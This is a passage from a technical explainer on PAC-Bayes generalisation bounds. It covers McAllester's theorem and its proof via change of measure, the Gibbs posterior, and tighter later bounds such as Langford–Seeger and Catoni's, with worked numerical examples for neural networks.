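# PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds: McAllester's theorem, bounded losses and average sharpness

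## What is a generalisation bound, and why is one needed?

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training examples. PAC-Bayes bounds are one family. David McAllester proved the first in the late 1990s, building on work by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson. Interest in PAC-Bayes bounds grew after 2017, when researchers computed informative ones for neural networks with millions of parameters.

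PAC is short for "probably approximately correct", a term that goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1984. Guedj (2019), in *A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning*, explains that "probably" means with a probability as high as one likes. "Approximately correct" means that the loss stays under a limit that approaches the best value as data accumulate. The name includes "Bayes" because the theorems use a prior and a posterior, terms from Bayesian statistics that have a looser meaning here.

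### Loss, risk and the gap between them

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The 0-1 loss, which counts errors, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Squared error is the square of the difference between prediction and truth, and suits quantities such as a person's height. Cross-entropy suits models that output probabilities. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so a confident mistake gives a large loss.

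The right loss depends on the use. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, gives the example of a fire alarm for a house worth 3,000,000 kroner, where a false alarm costs 2,000 and a missed fire costs the house. People often train neural networks on a different loss from the one they care about, because the error count changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. For example, Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, train on the two-class form of cross-entropy divided by ln 2, which is never smaller than the error count. Error counting gives a loss between 0 and 1, but squared error and cross-entropy have no upper limit, which complicates the theory.

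The population risk R(h) of a model h is its average loss on new data from the same source as the training data. We cannot compute it because we do not have all the data the source could produce. The training loss r(h) is the model's average loss on the n training examples, so it can be computed directly. The generalisation gap is R(h) − r(h).

Training loss is evidence about population risk only if the training examples and new examples are alike. The standard assumption is that they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same distribution and none influences another. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then used on Twitter, which violates this assumption. The bounds discussed here give no guarantee in such cases.

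### One model, fixed in advance

Suppose someone picks a model before looking at any data. Under error counting, each of its n results is like a toss of the same biased coin, and the training loss is the share of tosses that came up "wrong". Hoeffding's inequality limits how far that share can stray from the coin's true bias. For any loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|R(h) − r(h)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

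The probability here is over the draw of the training examples. The model and its population risk are fixed, and δ (delta) is the chance that the sample is misleading, as when a fair coin lands heads a thousand times in a row.

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is about 3.69 and the right-hand side is about 0.014. A model that gets 3% of the sample wrong therefore has a population risk between roughly 1.6% and 4.4%, unless the sample is among the 5% or fewer for which the bound fails. Halving the margin takes four times as much data, but reducing δ to one in a million only widens it to 0.027.

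The proof is short, and PAC-Bayes bounds reuse its steps. For a positive number λ, the exponential moment is the average of exp(λ × generalisation gap) over all the samples one might have drawn. If the losses are independent and lie between 0 and 1, this moment is at most exp(λ²/(8n)). This is the step that uses the bounded loss. Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k, so the chance of a gap above ε is at most exp(λ²/(8n) − λε). The best choice, λ = 4nε, turns this into exp(−2nε²). Allowing for errors in the other direction doubles this bound, and setting the result equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

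### Choosing the model after seeing the data

Learning means choosing a model because it did well on the data, and after that choice the guarantee no longer holds. Seldin compares it to picking an archer for a competition based on one trial shot each. Any poor archer has a small chance of hitting the bullseye, so with enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit it and be picked.

Seldin gives an extreme example of this, in which a learner tries to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. Say there are 20,000 students and the learner sees 10,000 of them. If the candidate models include every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers, one of them fits the sample perfectly and has zero training loss. But its predictions for students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the total, are no better than guesses,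 so its population risk is at least 1/4.

One remedy is to hold back some labelled data. The chosen model did not depend on those examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them directly. This holds only if nobody uses the held-back data to choose anything. If a developer tests two methods on that data and keeps the one with the better score, that score is biased again.

A good test set is usually the easiest way to find out how well a finished model does. But labels can be expensive, and a bound computed on the training data needs no more of them. Guedj adds that a bound also suggests a training method, which is to minimise the bound itself. Theorists value bounds mainly for explaining why a model generalises. A test score shows only that it does, whereas with a bound, good performance follows from some property of the model or of its training.

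The simplest bound that survives selection uses the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. Suppose there are M candidate models, listed before the data arrive. Allow each one a failure chance of δ/M. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all M models at once,

|R(h) − r(h)| ≤ √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

Since this holds for every model on the list, it holds for whichever one the learner picks. With n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and a million models, the margin is about 0.030, roughly twice the margin for a single model. With a trillion models, it is 0.040. The margin depends on the number of models only through its logarithm, so the list can be long. But the list in the birthday example has 2 to the power 20,000 entries, which gives a margin of 0.83, larger than the 0.5 error rate of a coin flip.

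Nothing requires an equal split of δ. Give each model h a weight P(h), with weights that add up to at most 1, and allow it a failure chance of P(h)δ. The same argument gives the Occam bound:

|R(h) − r(h)| ≤ √( ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(2/δ) ) / (2n) ).

Seldin calls δ a "confidence budget", which the analyst can divide unevenly among the models. In the million-model example, half of δ could go to one favourite and the rest could be split equally among the others. The favourite's margin falls from 0.0296 to 0.015, while the margin for every other model rises only to 0.0302. A bad choice of favourite therefore does little harm, but the analyst must make it before seeing the data. The list of models can also be infinite, provided their fractions of δ add up to at most 1.

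The name comes from one natural way of setting the weights. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (McAllester, 2013) assigns weight 2^(−b) to a model that takes b bits to write down. The term ln(1/P(h)) is then b ln 2, so models with shorter descriptions get narrower margins.

### Why counting fails for neural networks

A computer stores a neural network as a list of finite-precision numbers, so the Occam bound applies to it in principle. One image classifier discussed below has 1,649,402 parameters, which take about 53 million bits to describe at 32 bits each. With 50,000 training images, the bound limits the gap between the error rates on new images and training images to about 19, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Even at one bit per parameter, the limit would be above 3.

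A bound like this is vacuous, meaning that it is true but no better than what we know without any data.

Replacing the count of models with a more refined measure of the class does not solve the problem. The best-known measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the models in a class can label in every possible way. It applies to infinite classes, but for neural networks it is typically at least as large as the number of parameters. Dziugaite and Roy point out that on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, 72 units in the first layer are enough to make the VC bound vacuous. Each image has 784 pixels, so that layer alone has over 56,000 weights.

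In practice, training can reach the bad models that these measures allow for, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, replaced every label with a random one, and trained standard networks without changing the training settings. A network with 1,649,402 parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels but 9.78% on test images, which is chance level. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training and scored about 86% on test images. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

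A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples must also hold for the network trained on random labels, whose gap is about 0.90. It therefore cannot guarantee a gap below about 0.90 for the network trained on true labels, whose actual gap is about 0.14. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels, have the same problem because this complexity is close to its maximum for these networks.

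Explicit regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage complicated solutions, may shrink the class that training can reach, but Zhang and colleagues found that networks could often still fit random labels. Penalising large weights stopped one architecture from fitting them on CIFAR10 but not the others, and the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of them with its regularisers switched on.

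The difficulty remains a decade after the experiment. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) still treat it as an open puzzle why networks that fit their training data perfectly also predict well on new data, and they call bounds based on the size of the model class vacuous for modern networks.

### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

Seldin likens VC-type bounds to an all-you-can-eat buffet, where everyone pays at the entrance for the whole menu. PAC-Bayes bounds are more like a restaurant that charges guests on the way out for what they ate. The penalty in a PAC-Bayes bound depends on how far the data moved the learner, so it can differ between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels.

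The Occam bound breaks down when a model's weights can be any real numbers, because a continuous distribution P gives each single model h probability zero, which makes ln(1/P(h)) infinite. Selecting a distribution over models instead of a single model avoids this problem. *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Alquier, 2024) presents PAC-Bayes as an extension of the union bound to any set of models, finite or infinite.

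PAC-Bayes bounds involve two probability distributions over models. The prior, P, is fixed without looking at the data used in the bound. It need not express anyone's beliefs, and a poor choice makes the bound loose but not false. The posterior, Q, is any distribution chosen after seeing the data, whether or not it comes from Bayes' rule. The bounds primarily concern the population risk of a randomised predictor, which draws a fresh model from Q for each prediction. This risk is the average of R(h) over models drawn from Q.

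The distance between the two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(Q||P) = the average, over models h drawn from Q, of ln( Q(h) / P(h) ).

The KL divergence KL(Q||P) is zero when Q and P are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives positive probability to a set of models that has zero probability under P. KL(Q||P) and KL(P||Q) generally differ.

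Let P be uniform over a million models. If Q puts all its probability on one of them, the KL divergence KL(Q||P) is ln(1,000,000), about 13.8, which is the same term that the union bound gives for a million models. If a thousand models fit the data equally well and Q is uniform over them, the KL divergence drops to ln(1,000), about 6.9. Spreading Q over equally good models therefore gives a tighter bound than choosing one of them. McAllester's theorem essentially replaces the ln(1/P(h)) in the Occam bound with KL(Q||P).

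For neural networks the usual choice is a pair of Gaussian distributions over the weights. Let P have its centre at some weights w₀, for example the random values from which training started, and let Q have its centre at the trained weights w. Both add independent noise with the same standard deviation σ to every weight. Then

KL(Q||P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²),

the squared distance between the two sets of weights divided by twice the noise variance. To see why, take a set of weights drawn from Q. The log ratio of the densities there is its squared distance from w₀ minus its squared distance from w, all divided by 2σ². With d weights, the noise adds dσ² on average to both squared distances, and the two contributions cancel. McAllester's tutorial uses the special case w₀ = 0 and σ = 1, where the KL divergence is half the squared length of the weight vector.

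The formula no longer depends on the number of parameters. If training moves the weights a total distance of 10 and σ is 0.1, the KL divergence is 5,000. With 50,000 examples, this adds about 0.22 to the bound on the error rate, compared with 19 from counting bits. A larger σ would reduce this term further, but it would also add more noise to the trained weights, which usually raises the training loss.

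## What does McAllester's bound say, and how is it proved?

McAllester's theorem bounds the population risk of a randomised predictor in terms of its training loss, the KL divergence KL(Q||P) between the posterior Q and the prior P, and the number of examples. The proof reuses the argument behind Hoeffding's inequality and adds one inequality that converts a statement about the prior into one about the posterior.

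### Where the theorem came from

Bayesian methods let a researcher put background knowledge into a prior, while PAC guarantees hold whether or not that prior is right. In the late 1990s several people tried to get both advantages, including Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997) in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* and McAllester (1998) in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*. In the journal version, McAllester (1999) described the aim as combining an informative prior with a guarantee for every i.i.d. source of data.

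The 1998 theorem allowed only one kind of posterior. The learner uses the data to pick a set U of models, then draws a model from the prior restricted to U. The density ratio Q(h)/P(h) is 1/P(U) everywhere on U, so the KL divergence is ln(1/P(U)), which decreases as P(U) grows. McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*, extended the result to any posterior. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, gave a shorter proof and a stronger bound, and credited the improvement to Robert Schapire.

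Decision trees are one case McAllester had in mind. The usual method grows a large tree that overfits and then prunes it to a single smaller tree. One can instead keep a weighted mixture of the large tree's subtrees. There can be exponentially many subtrees with similar error rates, and a posterior spread over all of them has a much smaller KL divergence than one concentrated on a single subtree. McAllester's guarantee covers a predictor that draws one tree at random. He expected a vote among the trees to do better, but left a better guarantee for the vote as an open problem.

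### The statement

Write R(Q) for the population risk of the randomised predictor, and r(Q) for the average of r(h) over models h drawn from Q. Take a loss between 0 and 1, a prior P chosen without the data, and at least 8 examples. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, for every posterior Q at once,

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( ( KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / (2n) ).

Apart from the KL term, the only change from the Occam bound is 2√n in place of 2 inside the last logarithm.

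The constants come from later work. McAllester's own versions of the bound have larger constants, as this comparison for 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05 shows. Here, "margin" means the whole square-root term.

| Version | Added to KL | Divided by | Margin if KL = 0 | Margin if KL = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAllester, 1999 | ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8 | 2n − 1 | 0.0195 | 0.2245 |
| McAllester, 2003 | ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2 | 2n − 1 | 0.0126 | 0.2240 |
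| Modern | ln(1/δ) + ln(2√n) | 2n | 0.0095 | 0.2238 |

The modern constants halve the margin if the posterior stays close to the prior, but they make almost no difference for a neural network with a KL divergence in the thousands.

### From the prior to the posterior

Hoeffding's inequality applies to any model that someone fixed in advance. A model drawn from P counts as such a model, but a model drawn from Q does not, because Q depends on the data. The change-of-measure inequality links the two. Let E_P and E_Q stand for averages over models drawn from P and from Q. For any function f that assigns a number to each model,

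E_Q[f(h)] ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln E_P[exp(f(h))].

To prove it, first rewrite the average under P as an average under Q, giving each model the weight P(h)/Q(h) to correct for the change:

E_P[exp(f(h))] ≥ E_Q[ (P(h)/Q(h)) · exp(f(h)) ].

The two sides are equal if Q covers every model that P covers. Now take logarithms. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

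ln E_P[exp(f(h))] ≥ E_Q[ f(h) − ln(Q(h)/P(h)) ] = E_Q[f(h)] − KL(Q||P),

which is the inequality with its terms in a different order.

For example, let P be uniform over a million models, let f be 20 for one of them and 0 for the rest, and let Q put all its probability on the exceptional one. The left-hand side is 20. The KL divergence is 13.816 and the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under P is 6.187, so the right-hand side is 20.002. Q can put more probability than P on models with large f, but this increases the KL divergence, and the exponential makes even one such model contribute heavily to the average under P.

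Alquier notes that the inequality for a finite set of models appeared as an exercise in a 1959 book by Solomon Kullback. Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan proved the general case, and the inequality is usually named after them.

Now fix a positive number λ and let f(h) be λ times the generalisation gap of h. The inequality becomes

λ( R(Q) − r(Q) ) ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln M, where M = E_P[ exp( λ(R(h) − r(h)) ) ].

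M cannot be computed, because it contains the unknown population risks. But it depends on the sample and the prior and not on Q, so if M is small for the sample at hand, the inequality limits the gap of every posterior simultaneously. The theorem therefore covers all posteriors without having to split δ among them, which a union bound would require. A learner can try a thousand posteriors and keep the best, or stop a search early, and the guarantee still holds for the chosen posterior.

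### Swapping the two averages

It remains to show that M is rarely large. Let E_S stand for the average over all the samples that one might have drawn. Then

E_S[M] = E_S E_P[ exp( λ(R(h) − r(h)) ) ] = E_P E_S[ exp( λ(R(h) − r(h)) ) ].

The second equality swaps the order of averaging, which Tonelli's theorem allows because the exponential is never negative and P does not depend on the sample. The inner average is then taken over the data with the model held fixed, so Hoeffding's inequality applies.

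If P depended on the sample, the proof could not hold a model fixed while the sample varies, and the theorem would be false. If the learner in Seldin's birthday example could choose the prior after seeing the sample, it could put all of it on the model that memorised the sample. The KL divergence would then be zero, and the bound would give a population risk of at most 0.020, when the true risk is at least 1/4.

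The rule applies only to the data used to compute r(Q). Guedj describes the common workaround of splitting the sample in two, using one part to find a good prior and computing the bound on the other. The prior may also depend on the data distribution, as opposed to the sample itself, provided one can still find an upper bound on the KL divergence.

### Where the bounded loss comes in

Take one fixed model h and a loss between 0 and C. Its generalisation gap is the average of n independent terms, one per example, each equal to R(h) minus the loss on that example. Every term X has mean zero and lies in an interval of length C. Hoeffding's lemma limits its exponential moment: for any t,

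E[exp(tX)] ≤ exp(t²C²/8).

To see why, let ψ(t) be the logarithm of the left-hand side. Both ψ and its slope are zero at t = 0, the slope because X has mean zero. The second derivative of ψ at t is the variance of X after its distribution is reweighted in proportion to exp(tX). Reweighting keeps X in its interval, and a variable confined to an interval of length C has variance at most C²/4. So the second derivative is at most C²/4 everywhere, and integrating twice from 0 gives ψ(t) ≤ t²C²/8.

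The exponential of λ times the gap is a product of n such factors, each with t = λ/n. Because the examples are independent, their averages multiply, and

E_S[ exp( λ(R(h) − r(h)) ) ] ≤ exp( λ²C²/(8n) ).

The proof uses the bounded loss only in this step. If the loss is unbounded, the variance in the argument above has no upper bound, and the exponential moment can be infinite.

The right-hand side is the same for every model, so averaging over P leaves it unchanged, and E_S[M] is at most exp(λ²C²/(8n)).

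### The bound for a fixed λ

By Markov's inequality, M exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

ln M ≤ ln(1/δ) + λ²C²/(8n).

Putting this into the inequality for Q and dividing by λ gives, for every posterior Q at once,

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + ( KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ + λC²/(8n).

Alquier takes this form from work by Olivier Catoni in 2003 and builds his tutorial on it. It is simpler than McAllester's square root, but someone has to choose λ. A large λ shrinks the KL term and inflates the last term, and a small λ does the reverse. The two are equal when

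λ = √( 8n( KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ) ) ) / C,

and at that point their sum is as small as it can be:

C √( ( KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2n) ).

With 50,000 examples, a loss between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the best λ is about 44,700 and gives a margin of 0.224. The margin rises to 0.525 at λ = 10,000 and to about 5 at λ = 1,000, making the bound vacuous. A λ that is wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction raises the margin by only 25%.

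The best λ depends on KL(Q||P), which is unknown until the learner has seen the data and chosen Q. The theorem allows a failure probability of δ for each λ separately, and the bound may fail on different samples for different values of λ. Choosing λ after seeing the data therefore requires the same correction as picking the best of many models. If k values of λ are listed in advance, the union bound replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(k/δ), and the learner may then use whichever listed value gives the smallest bound.

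Alquier compares two lists of values for λ. The whole numbers from 1 to n add ln n to the KL term. The powers of e up to n add only about ln ln n, so he prefers them. Which list is better depends on the KL divergence. For the 50,000 examples above and a KL divergence of 10, the powers of e give a margin of 0.0126 and the whole numbers 0.0154. For a KL divergence of 5,000, the powers of e give 0.282 and the whole numbers 0.224. The 11 or so that the whole numbers add to the numerator is then negligible, but the closest power of e is only half the best λ.

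### Getting rid of λ

McAllester's square-root form has no λ in it. We get it by applying the change of measure to a different function, 2n times the squared gap. For any gap g, 2ng² is the largest value of λg − λ²/(8n) over all λ, so squaring the gap has the effect of using the best λ for every model. However, it also makes the exponential moment larger. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average of exp(λg − λ²/(8n)) over samples is at most 1 for any fixed λ, but the average of exp(2ng²) can grow with n.

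McAllester's 2003 proof controls that growth with Hoeffding's inequality, under which the gap exceeds x in either direction with probability at most 2 exp(−2nx²). For any distribution of the gap that satisfies this limit, the average of exp((2n − 1)g²) is at most 4n. The factor 2n − 1 becomes the denominator in his bound, and the terms ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2 come from ln(4n/δ), which is slightly smaller.

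Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, found the smaller constant, by a detour through coin tossing. Consider two coins, one that lands heads with probability r and another with probability R. The KL divergence between them is

kl(r, R) = r ln(r/R) + (1 − r) ln( (1 − r)/(1 − R) ).

By Pinsker's inequality, kl(r, R) is at least 2(R − r)². Dekel and Dvijotham (2011) give a quick proof in the lecture notes *PAC-Bayes Analysis*. As a function of r, the difference kl(r, R) − 2(R − r)² has second derivative 1/(r(1 − r)) − 4, which is never negative because r(1 − r) is at most 1/4. The difference and its slope are both zero at r = R, so the difference is never negative. It is therefore enough to bound the average of exp(n · kl(r(h), R(h))).

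For the error count this average has a surprisingly neat form. A model with population risk R makes exactly k errors in n examples with probability C(n,k) R^k (1 − R)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of n. In that case the exponential equals

( (k/n)/R )^k · ( (1 − k/n)/(1 − R) )^(n−k).

Multiplying the two cancels R and leaves C(n,k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k). This is the probability that a coin with bias k/n lands heads exactly k times in n tosses, so it is at most 1. The average is the sum of these terms over the n + 1 possible values of k, so it is at most n + 1, whatever the model's true error rate.

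Maurer used Stirling's formula for factorials to sharpen n + 1 to 2√n for 8 or more examples. This roughly halves the logarithmic term compared with an earlier version of the theorem. With 10,000 examples, a bound that previously had a 1 in 100 chance of failing now has a chance below 1 in 10,000. Maurer also showed that this limit on the average holds for any loss between 0 and 1, because replacing such a loss with a 0-1 loss of the same mean never lowers that average.

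The rest of the proof follows the same path as before. The swap of averages and Markov's inequality show that E_P[exp(2n(R(h) − r(h))²)] is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. The change of measure then gives, for every Q,

2n · E_Q[ (R(h) − r(h))² ] ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ).

The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the left-hand side is at least 2n(R(Q) − r(Q))². Dividing by 2n and taking the square root gives McAllester's bound. Because the argument limits the squared gap, the population risk is also unlikely to fall far below the training loss.

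It is unclear whether the √n is necessary. Maurer proved that for the error count the average of exp(n · kl) is at least √n, so removing the term would require a completely different proof. He considered Markov's inequality the loosest step in his argument. Later authors have tightened the bound mainly by keeping kl(r, R) instead of replacing it with the squared gap.

### The posterior that minimises the bound

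Since the fixed-λ bound holds for every posterior, a learner can look for the one that makes it smallest. Only two terms depend on Q, so the task is to minimise

r(Q) + KL(Q||P)/λ.

The first term rewards a good fit to the training data and the second penalises movement away from the prior. The change-of-measure inequality solves the problem directly. With f(h) = −λr(h), it states that no posterior can bring this sum below −(1/λ) ln E_P[exp(−λr(h))]. Equality in Jensen's inequality requires the quantity inside the average, (P(h)/Q(h)) · exp(−λr(h)), to be the same for all models. That happens for exactly one distribution:

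Q_λ(h) = P(h) · exp(−λr(h)) / Z,

where Z = E_P[exp(−λr(h))] is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Gibbs posterior, which borrows its name from statistical physics. For any other posterior Q, the sum exceeds its minimum by exactly KL(Q||Q_λ)/λ.

Suppose model A has prior probability 0.9 and training loss 0.20, and model B has prior probability 0.1 and training loss 0.10. At λ = 0 the Gibbs posterior equals the prior. It gives B a probability of 0.23 at λ = 10, 0.94 at λ = 50, and more than 0.999 at λ = 100. As λ grows without limit, the total probability of the models with the lowest training loss approaches 1.

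The posterior that minimises McAllester's square-root bound is also a Gibbs distribution, Q_λ, at least when the number of models is finite. McAllester showed in 2003, with slightly different constants, that λ = √(8n(KL + ln(1/δ))), which is the value that minimises the fixed-λ bound. The KL term depends on Q_λ, so λ appears on both sides of this equation. The equation can have several solutions, and some may be only local minima of the bound.

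The minimum value of the sum has a useful interpretation. Suppose that models with a training loss of at most ε make up a fraction v of the prior's probability. Then Z is at least v · exp(−λε), and the fixed-λ bound gives

R(Q_λ) ≤ ε + ( ln(1/v) + ln(1/δ) )/λ + λC²/(8n).

The bound is good if a large share of the prior fits the data well, and a single excellent model surrounded by bad ones helps much less. McAllester found that restricting the prior to models with nearly the same, well-chosen training loss gives a posterior almost as good as the best one. This is close to the restricted posterior of his 1998 theorem. *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025) shows similarly that, with high probability, the generalisation error of a single model drawn from the Gibbs posterior shrinks as the prior volume of models with similar or lower training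 loss grows. For neural networks, this suggests an advantage for flat minima, which are regions of weight space where the training loss stays low as the weights change.

Sampling from the exact Gibbs posterior is hard when there are millions of weights, so a common alternative is to minimise the bound over a simpler family, such as Gaussians. The resulting posterior is worse than Q_λ, but the guarantee still holds because the theorem covers every Q.

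### How the Gibbs posterior differs from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each model by its likelihood, the probability it assigns to the observed data. If the loss is cross-entropy, the likelihood of n independent labels is exp(−n · r(h)), because r(h) is the average negative log-probability of the labels. The Bayesian posterior is therefore the Gibbs posterior with λ = n. A smaller λ corresponds to raising the likelihood to the power λ/n, which statisticians call tempering.

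So the two formulas can coincide, but Bayes' rule fixes λ at n, while the best λ in the PAC-Bayes bound is proportional to the square root of n if the KL divergence stays the same. With 50,000 examples, a loss between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of 10 and δ = 0.05, the best λ is about 2,300, so the data move the posterior away from the prior much less than at λ = 50,000. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the bound as proved here does not apply to the ordinary Bayesian posterior unless the loss is capped.

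Bayesian learning and PAC-Bayes also have different justifications, which Shawe-Taylor (2021) compares in *An Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory and PAC-Bayesian Analysis*. In Bayesian learning, the prior and the statistical model determine a unique posterior, and the randomness in the data comes from the noise the model assumes. A PAC-Bayes bound holds for any prior, any posterior and any distribution of the data, and the Gibbs posterior is special only because it minimises one particular bound. The loss need not come from a probability model, so the same formula works for error counts.

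Work in Bayesian statistics also supports tempering. Guedj describes a proof by Peter Grünwald and colleagues that, when none of the candidate models is correct, a tempered posterior concentrates on the best available approximation to the truth, while the ordinary Bayesian posterior may not.

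## How have later bounds improved on McAllester's?

McAllester's bound adds the same margin whatever the training loss. With 10,000 examples, a KL divergence of 100 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.074 whether the posterior makes no training errors or gets 30% of the examples wrong. But we can estimate a coin's bias much more precisely if it never lands heads in 10,000 tosses than if it lands heads 3,000 times. Most later bounds for bounded losses exploit this difference. The loss below always lies between 0 and 1.

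### The Langford–Seeger bound

John Langford and Matthias Seeger replaced the plain difference between training loss and population risk with kl(r, R), the two-coin divergence from Maurer's proof. Write

K = ( KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior Q at once,

kl( r(Q), R(Q) ) ≤ K.

*PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) attributes this result, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, to Langford and Seeger in 2001 and Seeger in 2002. The proof is the same as the one above for McAllester's bound, without the step that replaces kl with a squared gap.

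The early version in Langford and Shawe-Taylor's *PAC-Bayes & Margins* (2002) has n + 1 in place of Maurer's 2√n. Replacing n + 1 with 2√n lowers K from 0.0112 to 0.0108 in the example, and from 0.0012 to 0.0008 when the KL divergence is zero.

### Inverting the bound

The unknown R(Q) appears inside a logarithm, so no formula isolates it. But kl(r, R) increases as R rises above r, so the bound on the population risk is the largest R for which kl(r, R) is at most K, which a computer can find by bisection.

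With a training error of 0.30 and K = 0.0108, the bound on the true error lies between 0.30 and 1. The midpoint, 0.65, gives a kl of 0.253, which is larger than K, so the bound is below 0.65. The next midpoints, 0.475 and 0.3875, are also too high, but 0.344 gives a kl of 0.004, so the bound lies between 0.344 and 0.3875. Each step halves the interval, so 20 steps locate the bound to within one millionth. It is 0.370 to three decimal places. Dziugaite and Roy used Newton's method, which needs fewer steps.

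With no training errors, the bound can be inverted exactly. Since kl(0, R) = −ln(1 − R), it becomes R ≤ 1 − exp(−K), which is close to K when K is small.

A quicker method is to use Pinsker's inequality, which implies that 2(R − r)² is at most K. R is then at most r + √(K/2), which is McAllester's bound. The inverted bound is therefore never looser, and the table shows how much tighter it is in the example.

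| Training error | McAllester's square-root form | Inverted Langford–Seeger bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.074 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 0.084 | 0.032 |
| 0.05 | 0.124 | 0.089 |
| 0.10 | 0.174 | 0.150 |
| 0.30 | 0.374 | 0.370 |

### Why the rates differ

When the gap R − r is small, kl(r, R) is about (R − r)² / (2r(1 − r)), where r(1 − r) is the variance of a coin toss with bias r. Pinsker's inequality replaces this variance with its largest possible value, 1/4. This makes the bound only slightly looser at r = 0.30, where the variance is 0.21, but much looser when r is near zero.

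At zero training error, the bound shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. A model with error rate R makes no mistakes on n examples with probability (1 − R)^n, or about exp(−nR), so an error rate many times larger than 1/n would almost certainly have produced at least one. If a model's true error rate is 0.30, however, its measured error rate on 10,000 examples typically varies by about 0.005 between samples, and this variation shrinks only like 1/√n.

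If the sample grows to a million examples and the KL divergence stays at 100, the square-root form at zero training error falls tenfold to 0.0074, while the inverted bound falls almost a hundredfold to 0.00011. At a training error of 0.30, both margins shrink about tenfold, to 0.0074 for the square-root form and 0.0068 for the inverted bound.

An explicit formula can show both rates at once. The second derivative of kl(r, R) with respect to r is 1/(r(1 − r)), which is at least 1/R for r below R. Integrating twice gives the refined Pinsker inequality, kl(r, R) ≥ (R − r)²/(2R). Solving for R yields

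R ≤ r + K + √(2rK + K²).

García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates for neural networks*, tightened this to

R ≤ r + K + √(2rK).

The K term shrinks like 1/n and the square root like 1/√n. The two are equal when r = K/2, so in the example the square root is the larger term once training error exceeds about 0.5%. An older formula of this kind, by Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin, had 2K in place of K, so the new one lowers the bound at zero training error from 0.022 to 0.011. At a training error of 0.30 the new formula gives 0.391, which is worse than McAllester's 0.374. García-Pérez and colleagues found that McAllester's square-root form remains the tightest simple formula over most combinations of r and K.

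Anyone who only wants to evaluate the bound can invert it numerically. Explicit formulas are mainly useful for training, because an optimiser needs gradients. The choice of formula affects which posterior training finds. In the example, raising the KL divergence by 1 adds 0.00034 to the square-root form at any training error. It adds 0.00033 to the inverted bound at a training error of 0.30, but only 0.0001 at zero. When the training error is near zero, minimising the square-root form therefore penalises movement away from the prior more than three times as heavily as the inverted bound would. García-Pérez and colleagues avoid this problem with an exact formula for the gradient of the inverted bound.

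The inverted bound is also not convex in Q, so a search can get stuck in a local minimum. *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound* (2016) proposes a form that is easier to minimise. By the refined Pinsker inequality, R − r is at most √(2RK), which is at most γR/2 + K/γ for any γ between 0 and 2. Rearranging gives

R ≤ r/(1 − γ/2) + K/(γ(1 − γ/2)).

This bound is convex in Q for fixed γ and convex in γ for fixed Q, so a learner can minimise over each in turn. For fixed γ, the best posterior is the Gibbs posterior with λ = γn. Unlike the λ in the fixed-λ bound above, γ may depend on the data without any correction, because a single inequality implies the bound for every γ.

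### Catoni's bound

Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, improved the fixed-λ bound. The version above uses Hoeffding's lemma to limit the exponential moment. For the error count, this moment has an exact formula. A model with error rate R makes an error on each example with probability R, so the average of exp(−λr(h)) over samples is

( 1 − (1 − exp(−λ/n))R )^n.

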